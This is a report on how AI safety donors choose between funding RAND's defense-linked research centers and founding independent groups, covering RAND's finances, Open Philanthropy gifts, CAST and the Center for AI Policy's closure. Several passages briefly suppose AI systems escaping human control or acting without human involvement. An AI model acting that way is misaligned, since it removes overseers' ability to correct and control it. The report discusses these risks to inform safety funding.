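# Funding Defense Research Centers or Founding Independent AI Safety Organizations

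## Defense research centers, AI safety donors and the choice between them

Some philanthropists think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. They fund AI safety, the field that tries to make such a catastrophe less likely. Much of the work is technical, but some is policy research, which involves working out what the US government should do about AI and getting the findings to officials who can use them.

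A donor who wants more policy research of this kind can give to an established center, meaning a research institution with long-standing defense clients. RAND is the best known. Or the donor can found an independent AI safety organization, a nonprofit that has its own board, has no government agency backing it and works only on AI risk. Donors have done both. Whether giving to an established center is a good use of money depends largely on what sort of institution RAND is, and the US government has a special legal category for institutions of this type.

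### What an FFRDC is

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research body that an outside organization, usually a nonprofit or a university, runs under a long-term agreement with a government agency. The agency, called the center's sponsor, oversees the center and provides most of its work. The federal purchasing rule *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires the center to meet a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. The center gets privileged access to government and supplier data, and in exchange it accepts limits on its other work.

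The arrangement behind defense research centers dates from the Second World War. Almost all American scientists then worked in universities and private industry, and the military borrowed them to build radar and work out how to hunt submarines. When the war ended, most of them wanted to go home. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), a background paper for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, explains why the services did not simply hire scientists. Civil service terms could not attract the people they wanted, and an employee would find it awkward to judge equipment that a superior had ordered. A manufacturer could hardly judge its own products or its rivals'. A private nonprofit that had nothing to sell and worked closely enough with the military to see secret data avoided these problems.

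The Defense Department sponsored more than 70 such centers between the war and 1991. Ten remained by 1995, and most of the others had carried on without the status. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* still gives the number as ten, though the membership has changed slightly. Nobody can found an FFRDC with private money, because the status comes from an agency, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1995 that the law barred the Defense Department from creating any more. Government policy from 1984 also expected at least 70 percent of a center's support to come from the government, so a donor could not become the main funder of an existing one either.

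Many of the Energy Department's laboratories are government property that contractors operate. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes FFRDCs this way, but the description does not fit RAND, a private corporation that works mainly in its own facilities.

Consulting firms can do much of the same analysis, and by the 1990s many did. But a firm has to make a profit and compete for its contracts, and it can sell to the industries it studies. An FFRDC's sponsor reviews the need for the center every five years and usually renews the agreement without competition, so the center can keep specialists on a subject through years when nobody is buying studies of it. Critics have long complained that the centers are expensive, and Congress has capped what the Defense Department may spend on them. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote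 that the government ordinarily looks for the lowest price above a minimum quality, but with FFRDCs it looks for the highest quality under a spending ceiling.

A university center has more freedom than an FFRDC to pick its questions, and academics advance by publishing. Universities have tended to see classified work as a poor fit with open inquiry, and over the decades FFRDCs shifted from campuses toward freestanding nonprofits. An advocacy group differs even more from an FFRDC, because it starts with a position it wants the government to adopt rather than a question from a sponsor. In Jordan Schneider's interview *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, RAND president Jason Matheny said that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results.

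### RAND's parts and RAND's money

People often speak of RAND as if it were an FFRDC. Strictly, it is a nonprofit corporation that operates four of them, alongside a good deal else. RAND gives the sponsors and subjects of the four as follows; the last row, for contrast, is the division that houses its AI centers. (The "Secretary of War" is the Secretary of Defense under the title that the administration has used since September 2025.)

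| Unit of RAND | An FFRDC? | Sponsor | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project AIR FORCE | Yes | Air Force | Aerospace power, strategy, technology, resources |
| Arroyo Center | Yes | Army | Force design, readiness, personnel, weapons development |
| National Defense Research Institute | Yes | Office of the Secretary of War | Defense strategy, intelligence, acquisition, threat assessment |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Yes | Department of Homeland Security | Preparedness, acquisition, threats, regulation |
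| Global and Emerging Risks | No | None | AI, biological threats, China, grand strategy, forecasting |

Philanthropic money for AI work mostly comes in through that last row. RAND lists Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of its Global and Emerging Risks division. The division contains the Center on AI, Security, and Technology and a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). RAND says the first of these builds on two earlier centers, one of them the Technology and Security Policy Center. Matheny allocated a $6 million gift to that earlier center, which Open Philanthropy had left to his discretion. Some of the money goes to other parts of RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, the foundation's entry for a smaller gift in May 2025, lists RAND's graduate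 school and a technology policy training program among the recipients.

A donor to RAND therefore funds work near an FFRDC rather than the FFRDC itself, and the gift does not by itself bring an FFRDC's access to government data. The boundary inside RAND is also less clear than the table suggests. The division that runs the homeland security FFRDC also does research for private foundations, according to RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center*. Researchers choose many of their own projects through what Matheny, talking to Schneider, called an internal labor market, and a team leader on one project may be a team member on the next. If that market spans the divisions, the same researchers can do both sponsored and philanthropic work, even though the contracts and accounts are separate. Donors disagree about how much being near an FFRDC is worth.

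RAND is large by the standards of AI safety. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* report total revenue of $555.7 million for the year to 30 September 2025. Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million of this, and federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the contract and grant revenue that RAND earned in the United States. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100*, a ranking of government contractors, places RAND 99th with $262.9 million, of which $171.0 million was for defense.

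RAND's accounts show that contributions rose from $32.7 million in 2024 to $96.7 million in 2025, or from about 6 percent of revenue to about 17 percent. These figures cover gifts to the whole institution for any purpose, not just AI safety. RAND also counts an unconditional pledge in full in the year it is made, even if the cash arrives over several years, and its uncollected pledges nearly doubled over the same period, to $49.5 million. A single donor accounted for roughly 68 percent of those pledges (before discounting). Even so, private giving is now a significant part of RAND's revenue, and a good part of it depends on very few people.

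Government contracts remain much bigger. On 2 July 2026 the Pentagon announced a $452.5 million task order for the National Defense Research Institute for research, modeling and wargames. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the order falls under a contract worth up to $985.6 million and that the institute's previous award, in 2021, was worth up to $417 million over five years. According to the Pentagon notice, reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, the government committed no funds at the time of the award, and the $985.6 million figure assumes that it exercises every option. The notice also gives a completion date of 1 August 2026, a month after the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with work on this scale. It would be unwise to convert either of the new figures into an annual rate.

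A gift of $6 million is small by comparison, at a little over 1 percent of the task order or of one year's revenue. But someone who has run such a center could fairly reply that size is the wrong comparison, because the two kinds of money do different jobs. A RAND contract specifies the study, its stages and the date of the final report, while the chief executive can allocate a discretionary gift as he or she sees fit. RAND describes philanthropy as its way to reach questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Matheny told Schneider in about 2023 that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money in absolute terms as in its early years, and he credited foundations along with some especially ambitious government projects. A few million dollars in discretionary gifts may therefore shape the research agenda more than the same sum in contracts.

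MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) are two other established centers. MITRE is mainly an engineering organization. Its National Security Engineering Center, which dates from 1958, helps the Defense Department specify, buy and connect complicated systems. IDA's work is closer to RAND's. It manages three FFRDCs, the largest of which studies weapons, costs and organization for the Office of the Secretary of War. The National Science Foundation sponsors another, the Science and Technology Policy Institute. The well-documented AI safety gifts to an established center went to RAND, so any comparison must rely mainly on RAND, and MITRE or IDA might handle such money differently.

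### Private money in defense research before AI

Foundations were funding defense research centers long before AI safety became a common concern. RAND began in March 1946 as a $10 million Air Force contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company to study intercontinental warfare. The Air Force located it in California to spare the researchers routine requests from Washington. Other aircraft makers suspected that Douglas would profit from having the Air Force's advisers on its payroll, and Douglas came to suspect that officials were denying it contracts to look fair. By 1948 both sides wanted to separate RAND from Douglas, and as the Office of Technology Assessment recounts, the Ford Foundation provided the initial funding for an independent nonprofit, the RAND Corporation.

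The money was a loan. Accounts of the amount differ slightly, even those from the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. One describes an interest-free loan and a guarantee of a private bank loan that together gave RAND $1 million in operating capital. Another, *RAND Corporation*, puts the interest-free loan alone at $1 million, with the guarantee in addition. Either way, the Ford Foundation was funding RAND's independence from a manufacturer, while the Air Force continued to fund most of the research. In 1952 Ford enlarged the loan so that RAND could diversify its research, which is closer to what AI safety donors are doing now.

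Ford also helped fund the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). The Defense Department had an in-house group for evaluating weapons, and officials concluded that it needed analysts who were free of direct government administration. *Institute for Defense Analyses*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates IDA's founding to April 1956, "with financial assistance from the Ford Foundation." By IDA's own account, a consortium of universities oversaw it.

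These precedents show that private funding for a defense research center is not unusual. They are weaker evidence on whether a donor with strong views about one subject can improve such a center's work on that subject, because starting capital for a general-purpose institution is a different kind of gift.

### The donors, and the two kinds of nonprofit

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and this report uses the older name for anything it did before then. It advises donors and directs their grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Many of Coefficient Giving's staff, like many people in AI safety, come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

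The organization started making AI safety grants in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that it then saw few policies it could confidently back. It was unclear even whether tighter regulation would lower the risk or raise it by pushing development to countries with weaker standards. So it first funded academic research, new institutions and training for people who might be useful later. Its listed approaches still include supporting think tanks and academic centers as "institutional homes" for researchers. This means the biggest donor in the field has never had to commit to one type of institution, though smaller donors often have to.

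The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the other funder readers will see most often. It organizes rounds of grant recommendations, mainly for money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. RAND lists Tallinn himself, but not the fund, among its supporters.

American tax law also affects what each kind of grantee can do. RAND, like most research charities and universities, is a 501(c)(3) organization under the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts to it from taxable income. In return, such organizations must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying (asking legislators to vote for or against particular bills, or urging the public to ask them) can be only an insubstantial part of their activity. Publishing a nonpartisan analysis of a bill does not count as lobbying, nor does testimony that a congressional committee has requested in writing, so a think tank can work quite closely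 on legislation without breaking the rule.

A 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and may do some campaign work if that is not its main activity. Gifts to it are not deductible as charitable contributions. A private foundation pays a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, so money for a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying tends to come from individuals. Founders of a new group can set up a charity, a 501(c)(4), or a linked pair. Donations to RAND pay for research and advice, so a donor who wants someone to press Congress for a particular law will need another organization to do it.

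### The choice as a donor faces it

Suppose a donor has $5 million for AI policy and no strong attachment to any institution. If the donor gives it to RAND, the president or a center director will decide much of how it is used, within an organization that has half a billion dollars in yearly revenue, four long-term agreements with federal agencies and nearly eighty years of history. The same sum would be most of the early budget of a new group, whose founders could hire people already committed to the problem and work on nothing else, but would have to build their own contacts. The donor could also choose something in between, such as a new center inside a university. Donors and their critics disagree about how quickly and cheaply each option turns money into advice, how much credibility and access to secrets matter and whether a newcomer can get them, who controls the agenda, and what happens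 to the work once the funding becomes publicly known.

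## The case for funding established centers

The first argument for giving the $5 million to RAND is that federal officials already read its work. RAND has advised some federal agencies for decades, and the officials who commission its studies know how to use them. Matheny told Schneider that most of RAND's questions come from career civil servants, who may have spent twenty years on the same hard problem and who stay when administrations change. He was speaking in about 2023, before the deep cuts to the federal workforce in 2025, so this may be somewhat less true now. A new organization would have to find these officials and then persuade them to read a report from a group they had never heard of.

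Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), argues in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that the center can bring technologists, security officials and policymakers together because it understands the technical side of AI and biotechnology and has "credibility with the national security community." Many AI safety organizations could claim the technical knowledge, but probably few could also claim that credibility.

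RAND also has the things a founder would spend the first year or two building. It has recruiters, accountants, a graduate school and a peer review process for every research report. Matheny told Schneider that RAND probably runs more classified war games than any other think tank. He also pointed out that innovative groups are often part of much larger institutions and use their infrastructure.

Finally, because sponsors choose most of RAND's questions, a few million dollars that its president is free to allocate can start work that no agency has asked for. If the early results are useful, agencies may then ask for more and pay for it.

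There is some evidence that people outside RAND use the work. The best example is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report about protecting the numbers that encode everything a model has learned. Anyone who steals them has the model. The report introduced the term Security Level 5 (SL5) for defenses that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. A separate group has since drafted a standard for such defenses, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and credits RAND with the terminology. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, held a workshop on data center security. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by RAND researcher Jair Aguirre on RAND's standard for a lower level, SL3, directly after a talk on SL5. RAND says that many frontier AI labs now use the standard that Nevo's work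 set. The workshop and the SL5 draft are better evidence than RAND's own description, but they show only that specialists have adopted RAND's terms, not how well any company guards its weights. RAND also had a part in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

### The record of gifts

Open Philanthropy made six gifts to RAND under its AI program between April 2023 and May 2025 and let Matheny decide how to spend each one.

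| Date | Sum | What Matheny allocated it to | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China studies center | Luke Muehlhauser |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | — |
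| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China studies center | Luke Muehlhauser |
| **Total** | **$32 million** | | |

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, and Levin worked on its AI governance and policy team. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the biosecurity program, recommended a separate gift of $14 million. Open Philanthropy also left that money to Matheny's discretion, and he designated it for research and training in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. This gift brings the total to $46 million.

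Not all of the $32 million paid for AI research. Some went to a China center and a graduate school, which cover many other subjects. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, the entry for October 2023, does not break down the $10.5 million by its four uses.

Tax filings partly confirm these figures. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from the filings, lists nine payments from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, totaling $39.3 million. Four of them match the gifts of April and October 2023 and April and July 2024 to the dollar. A $10 million payment in 2023 matches none of the AI gifts and may be a first installment for biosecurity. None of the payments is $6 million, so the August 2024 gift probably arrived in parts. The filings describe all nine payments as general support, which is consistent with gifts that the president was free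 to allocate.

The table may also be incomplete. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, lists the donors who gave at least $100,000 in the 2025 financial year. Under unrestricted gifts, it lists the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that holds donors' money and pays it out on their advice, "as recommended by Coefficient Giving." Some of Coefficient Giving's support may therefore reach RAND through the trust instead of Good Ventures, so $32 million is best treated as a minimum.

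### How a discretionary gift works

When Good Ventures funded a RAND study of marijuana legalization in Vermont, it knew the question, the lead researcher, the budget and the deadline before it paid anything. A new state law in 2014 had required an official to report on the consequences of legalization but provided no money for the study. Beau Kilmer, who led the work at RAND, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and the state had found $20,000. RAND asked for funding, and Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. Open Philanthropy handled its first small piece of AI work at RAND in much the same way, with a planning grant of $30,751 for Andrew Lohn to explore methods of AI assurance, or ways of checking that an AI system will behave as intended.

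The gifts since 2023 follow a different order. A program officer recommends a sum for the institution, the president decides how to divide it, and the funder publishes the result. Matheny did not need a finished proposal for each study, and he could pay for things that project grants rarely cover, such as a training program or the early costs of a new center. But the donor can no longer insist on a particular study and loses an easy way to tell whether the money worked. Good Ventures could at least check that the Vermont grant had produced a report.

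It is hard to know how much freedom Matheny had in practice. The funder's entries name the uses, so the two sides had discussed them by the time of publication, and perhaps before the payment. A president who wants another gift also has reason to choose uses the donor will approve of. Good Ventures' May 2025 entry, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, lists the same four uses as the October 2023 entry. By then the gifts look more like regular support for existing programs than money for trying new things.

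### What the money started

The first gift launched the training program and the research fund. The training program appears to be the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, which Matheny was advertising when he spoke to Schneider. Fellows chose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and spent the other 20 percent on policy analysis for officials, work that could put them in contact with an assistant secretary of defense. A donor who thinks the government lacks people who understand AI may value the fellows as much as anything they write. The research fund pays for work on emerging technology and security that policymakers could use.

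The China center is now the RAND China Research Center, led by Jude Blanchette. The graduate school is now the RAND School of Public Policy, and its *Public Policy Graduate Programs* lists master's degrees in technology policy and national security policy alongside the doctorate. It is unclear whether the gifts paid for those degrees.

The Technology and Security Policy Center grew the most. RAND later merged it with the Meselson Center, which worked on AI security and biosecurity, to form CAST. The combined center had about 75 full-time staff less than three years after the two original centers started, according to RAND's job advertisement *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. Nevo, the founding director, came from Google, where Nevo led a team that applied machine learning to flood forecasting and other humanitarian work. RAND's *Staff* lists separate heads for AI policy (Bill Zito),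 AI security (Erich Devendorf), the overlap of AI and biology (Steph Guerra), and biological risk and resilience (Henry Willis).

CAST studies a wider range of topics than most AI safety organizations. Besides security and biological risk, it studies how much computing power frontier AI needs, where the electricity will come from, and how to use AI systems as research analysts. It also works on mirror life, a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that could endanger people, animals and plants. The advertisement lists four key publications, which are *Securing AI Model Weights* and studies on verifying international agreements, expanding energy production for AI, and preventing the creation of mirror life.

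*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, is a good example of what the center can do with money that no sponsor controls. The center chose the subject and paid for the work from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The report describes data centers that could run trained AI models while keeping them safe from the most advanced state attackers. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts and uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the protocols connecting the parts behave as specified. Such a facility would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and few people could enter it, so the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. According to Nevo, the US government and frontier AI labs have received the center's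 recommendations on secure data centers.

More recent work deals more with strategy. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* features a September 2026 paper on how the United States should prepare for artificial superintelligence, and observations from a war game about AI in a future conflict with China. Some people who worry about AI risk would be glad that RAND takes superintelligence seriously, but others might be less happy that the paper covers how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage.

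CAST also runs Canary, a joint project with METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. According to RAND's *Canary*, the project aims to find risks before developers release new systems, combining RAND's policy research with METR's expertise in evaluating how AI behaves when it acts by itself. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that Canary received about $38 million from donors convened by the Audacious Project, a funding collaboration housed at TED. About $17 million of that went to METR. If the rest went to RAND, it received about $21 million, twice the largest gift in the table. Donors to this project did not have to choose between RAND and an independent organization. Nevo said in July 2026 that AI models could barely do anything of concern when the evaluations began three years earlier, but can now use remotely operated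 laboratories to design and make "potentially concerning products" without human involvement, and are getting closer to synthesizing pathogens.

All this is a lot for a center that did not exist in 2022, but it is less clear that the gifts changed RAND's direction. Matheny told Schneider that RAND had about 2,000 people, so the center's staff of 75 is under 4 percent of the total, and some of them work on biology. CAST does draw in researchers from other parts of RAND, and its subjects seem to have gained prominence there. In January 2026, RAND (2026) made Jim Mitre its chief research officer, responsible for leading its US research and setting priorities. Mitre had previously run Global and Emerging Risks, the division that houses CAST. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, took over the division in March (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). Mitre's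 promotion could have many causes, but the person now setting RAND's research priorities at least knows the donor-funded work well.

### Was the funder backing RAND or Matheny?

Open Philanthropy gave two brief reasons in its entry for the first gift. It wrote that it had "been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security" and listed three places where he had done that work. It then added that RAND was "well-positioned to use such funding to great impact." A year later, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* repeated both reasons in almost the same words.

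Jason Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops advanced technology for the US intelligence agencies. He then became the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the Biden White House, he led policy on technology and national security at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He became president of RAND in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*.

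The first gift came nine months after Matheny became RAND's president. RAND had the same sponsors, the same review process and much the same reputation in 2021 as in 2023, yet the filings that Grantable compiled, which go back to 2020, show no payments from Good Ventures to RAND before 2023. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Georgetown center where Matheny worked before RAND and, as Schneider put it in the interview, gave him a lot of latitude there. It then did the same at RAND. Both comparisons suggest that the funder was backing Matheny himself.

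These are only two comparisons, though, and interest in AI policy also grew quickly in the months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Open Philanthropy had also spent years unsure which policies it could support. It might have gone to RAND in 2023 under any competent president who cared about the subject.

Later events give more support to the case for the institution. The entries for October 2023, August 2024 and May 2025 no longer praise Matheny, although they are so brief that this is weak evidence. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* also records $1 million that Jaan Tallinn gave to the center by name in 2025, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and RAND thanks Founders Pledge and Longview, two organizations that advise donors, among the division's supporters. A donor who gives to the center by name, as Tallinn did, is relying on Nevo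 and the staff at least as much as on the president.

Matheny would probably not accept a sharp distinction. He told Schneider that the people on a project account for most of the difference in how it turns out. But the same people at a small new think tank would not have had RAND's clients or its war games. The gifts seem to have depended on both an institution that officials already listened to and a president whom the donor trusted and who had real power to allocate money.

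This narrows the case, because a donor cannot conclude from RAND's experience that giving the head of MITRE or IDA $5 million to spend at their discretion would do as much. Without a leader like Matheny, the safer choice would be a project grant like the one for Vermont, or a gift to a particular team, but either would give up much of the flexibility that made the RAND gifts attractive. Matheny was still president when RAND announced Chorev's appointment in March 2026, so nobody has yet seen what happens to these programs under someone else. CAST now has its own director, staff and donors, which should help it survive a change of president. The research fund looks more exposed, since a new president could redirect it to other subjects. A donor who backs a person also attracts that person's critics, as Open Philanthropy found when the press and Congress took an interest in the gifts.

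### Would RAND have paid for the work anyway?

Skeptics of these gifts also worry that money is interchangeable. Suppose Matheny had planned to spend $3 million of RAND's own funds on AI in 2023, and then a donor gave him $5.5 million for AI work. He could spend the gift on AI and move the $3 million to health policy. RAND's AI work would grow by only $2.5 million, and the donor would have unknowingly paid for $3 million of health research. The danger is greatest with discretionary gifts, because the donor has agreed not to specify a project and so has little to check.

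Open Philanthropy knew about this problem. In the section of its Vermont grant write-up on "room for more funding and fungibility," it concluded that without the grant the state would still get a report, since the law required one, but that cheaper and presumably less experienced researchers would write it. It also noted that Kilmer had asked other foundations for funding without success, and that RAND's rates seemed fairly high. The entry for the April 2023 gift, which was more than fifty times as large, is five sentences long and does not discuss the question, though the program officers may well have considered it in private.

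The evidence from RAND's side is indirect. Around 2020, *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners* put RAND's revenue at $357 million, including $21 million from foundations. For the 2025 financial year, RAND reports $32.2 million from foundations and another $59.2 million in contributions. The categories may not match exactly, but private money has clearly grown, so the AI gifts did not simply replace money from other donors. These figures don't show what RAND did with its own funds.

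RAND puts some of its own money into this work. The secure data center report drew on operating income as well as gifts, and Canary's related research draws on RAND's discretionary research funds. A skeptic can say this proves RAND was willing to pay for AI research all along, while a supporter can answer that the gifts plainly did not displace RAND's own money. Both have a point, but the amounts would settle the question, and neither funding statement includes them.

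The layoffs of 2025 are just as ambiguous. RAND cut 192 jobs across its offices that October. Surf Santa Monica (2025) reported that 73 of them were at the headquarters, including policy analysts, policy researchers and engineers. An institution that is short of money has strong reason to use any funds it can reallocate. Yet RAND made these cuts within weeks of closing a financial year in which it reported $59.2 million in contributions, which suggests that it could not, or would not, use the gifts to keep everyone. The cuts also weaken the claim that a donor to RAND can count on existing staff. CAST also had to hire many of its people, as a new organization would.

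The size of CAST is probably the best evidence that the gifts added to what RAND would have done anyway. If each of its 75 staff costs $250,000 a year with overhead, which is a guess, the center needs almost $19 million a year. The six AI gifts averaged about $15 million a year over the 25 months from the first to the last, and much of that went to fellowships, the graduate school and the China center, so CAST must depend heavily on other donors, on Canary and on RAND itself. Without any gifts, RAND would plausibly have found two or three million dollars a year for the center, because every large policy institution expanded its AI work after 2022. RAND is unlikely to have found $19 million a year, because so much of its revenue is tied to particular contracts.

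So a donor should expect some displacement, though probably not enough to offset most of the gift. Giving to a named center, as Tallinn did, reduces the risk, especially if the donor asks RAND what it spent on the subject the year before and what it will spend the year after. But it also gives the president less freedom to move the money to a better use.

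## The case for founding independent organizations

A donor who founds a group that works only on AI risk does not have to worry that its president will move the money to health policy. People who prefer founding new groups usually care more about doing work that RAND could not do with any amount of money, which they think includes some of the most useful work on AI risk.

### What an independent group is free to do

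On this view, someone has to tell members of Congress that AI could kill an enormous number of people, propose a bill that would make this less likely, and ask for their votes. Someone also has to object publicly when the Pentagon uses AI recklessly or a company releases a system it cannot control. RAND can lobby only a little, and campaigning for a bill or against a federal client would put the rest of the institution at risk. A group founded for this purpose has no federal clients to lose.

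Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, argued in 2025 that such groups should concentrate on Congress. Congress can override the wishes of very rich companies, and it seldom repeals its own laws. Executive orders are much less durable. For example, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, and his successor canceled it.

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, made a broader version of the argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Governments and companies already know of precautions they have not taken. For example, the United States still does not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, although the government's AI Action Plan mentions the idea. The essay blames this mostly on officials who have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic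 risk. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that 518 mentioned cyber, 32 discussed biological risk and 15 mentioned superintelligence. More research would not help much if hardly anybody is telling officials what existing research shows.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt that independence is enough. It reports that almost all the think tanks whose staff talk freely about extinction in private are vague about it in public. About ten civil society groups drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, but it had also taken the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which its head now thinks was a mistake. These groups had no Pentagon contract to protect, but they wanted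 officials to keep inviting them, and a new organization will want that too.

Supporters also expect an independent group to keep working on its subject when official interest fades. Congress became alarmed about AI in the spring of 2023, after warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman. In Green-Lowe's account, the opportunity was wasted because people worried about AI had neither a bill to offer nor anyone in Washington to argue for it. A disaster might create another opportunity, but nobody can predict when. A group with a bill already drafted and staff whom congressional aides know could then act within days. To be ready, it would need donors willing to fund it through years of waiting, and CAIP did not have such donors.

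### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP opened in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe joined as legislative director and ended up running the organization, editing its model bill, and writing its funding applications. CAIP had no fundraiser on staff until October 2024. The team reached its full size of ten in January 2025, a few months before the money ran out.

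The center openly sought to persuade Congress to pass what it called strong AI safety legislation. In April 2024 it published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to pay for private audits. A small new government office could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. The bill would also make developers share liability for catastrophes and let groups of people sue once their losses reached $1 billion. The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report large sales of AI chips. The government would have emergency powers to act at once if an AI system was escaping human control. A second version in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on officials, to appeal to Republicans.

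CAIP thought it could ask for little more than this. When its staff brought up a ban or a pause on superintelligence, congressional aides stared blankly and the meetings ended quickly. Aides listened more respectfully to proposals for mandatory audits.

CAIP was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without limit. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and it met most of the aides who handled AI for members of Congress about once a quarter. It ran panels on subjects that aides already followed, such as AI and music, to meet people who would not have come to a talk about extinction. In February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI, and Representative Bill Foster attended for half an hour.

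These figures mostly measure effort. The best evidence of influence is that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. According to Green-Lowe, the edits would, for example, strengthen a safety office or protect its officials' funding. Green-Lowe did not name the offices, because that would have broken Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot judge how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. One would have provided $5 million to develop ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers, and CAIP was the only organization listed as an endorser. This suggests CAIP was doing work that others had neglected. Its staff later admitted that they did not really know what difference the center had made.

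CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. Open Philanthropy's first gift to Matheny at RAND would have covered that for more than three years. In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month, and Green-Lowe published an appeal for donations. The appeal did not raise enough, and the center closed in the middle of the year.

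### Why CAIP's money ran out

Raising money had been easy in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to recruit a new employee and one hour to raise that person's salary for the year. Then funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and six other institutions and individuals all declined to help. They gave Green-Lowe no specific criticism of the work. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money.

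CAIP's staff gave two explanations after it closed. One was that the center had made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its founders disagreed about direction, and two of them left early. People who knew the funders told former staff that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The other was that funders expected far more of advocates than of researchers, and that most grant assessors come from research and favor what they know.

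The grants funders did make fit the first explanation better. Open Philanthropy recommended a large gift from Good Ventures to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed CAIP and several similar organizations. So at least two of the main funders were willing to fund advocacy, and one of them turned CAIP down. But CAIP was a stronger organization in 2025 than when donors were writing checks after half an hour. By then, each of its three lobbyists and policy lawyers in government relations had at least ten years' experience working with Congress. Perhaps the early money came too easily, and the donors had since heard about the staff turnover. The political climate had also changed, and some donors may have grown nervous about press coverage that linked advocates to their funders.

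Readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested a less flattering reason, that many large funders own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do. This is hard to rule out, but Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, was one of CAIP's supporters.

CAIP's tax status also hurt it, because foundations could not safely pay for its lobbying. CAIP was setting up a partner charity, and one donor had promised money to it, but the tax authorities had not yet approved the charity. Founders who plan to pair a lobbying group with a charity would do well to start the charity first.

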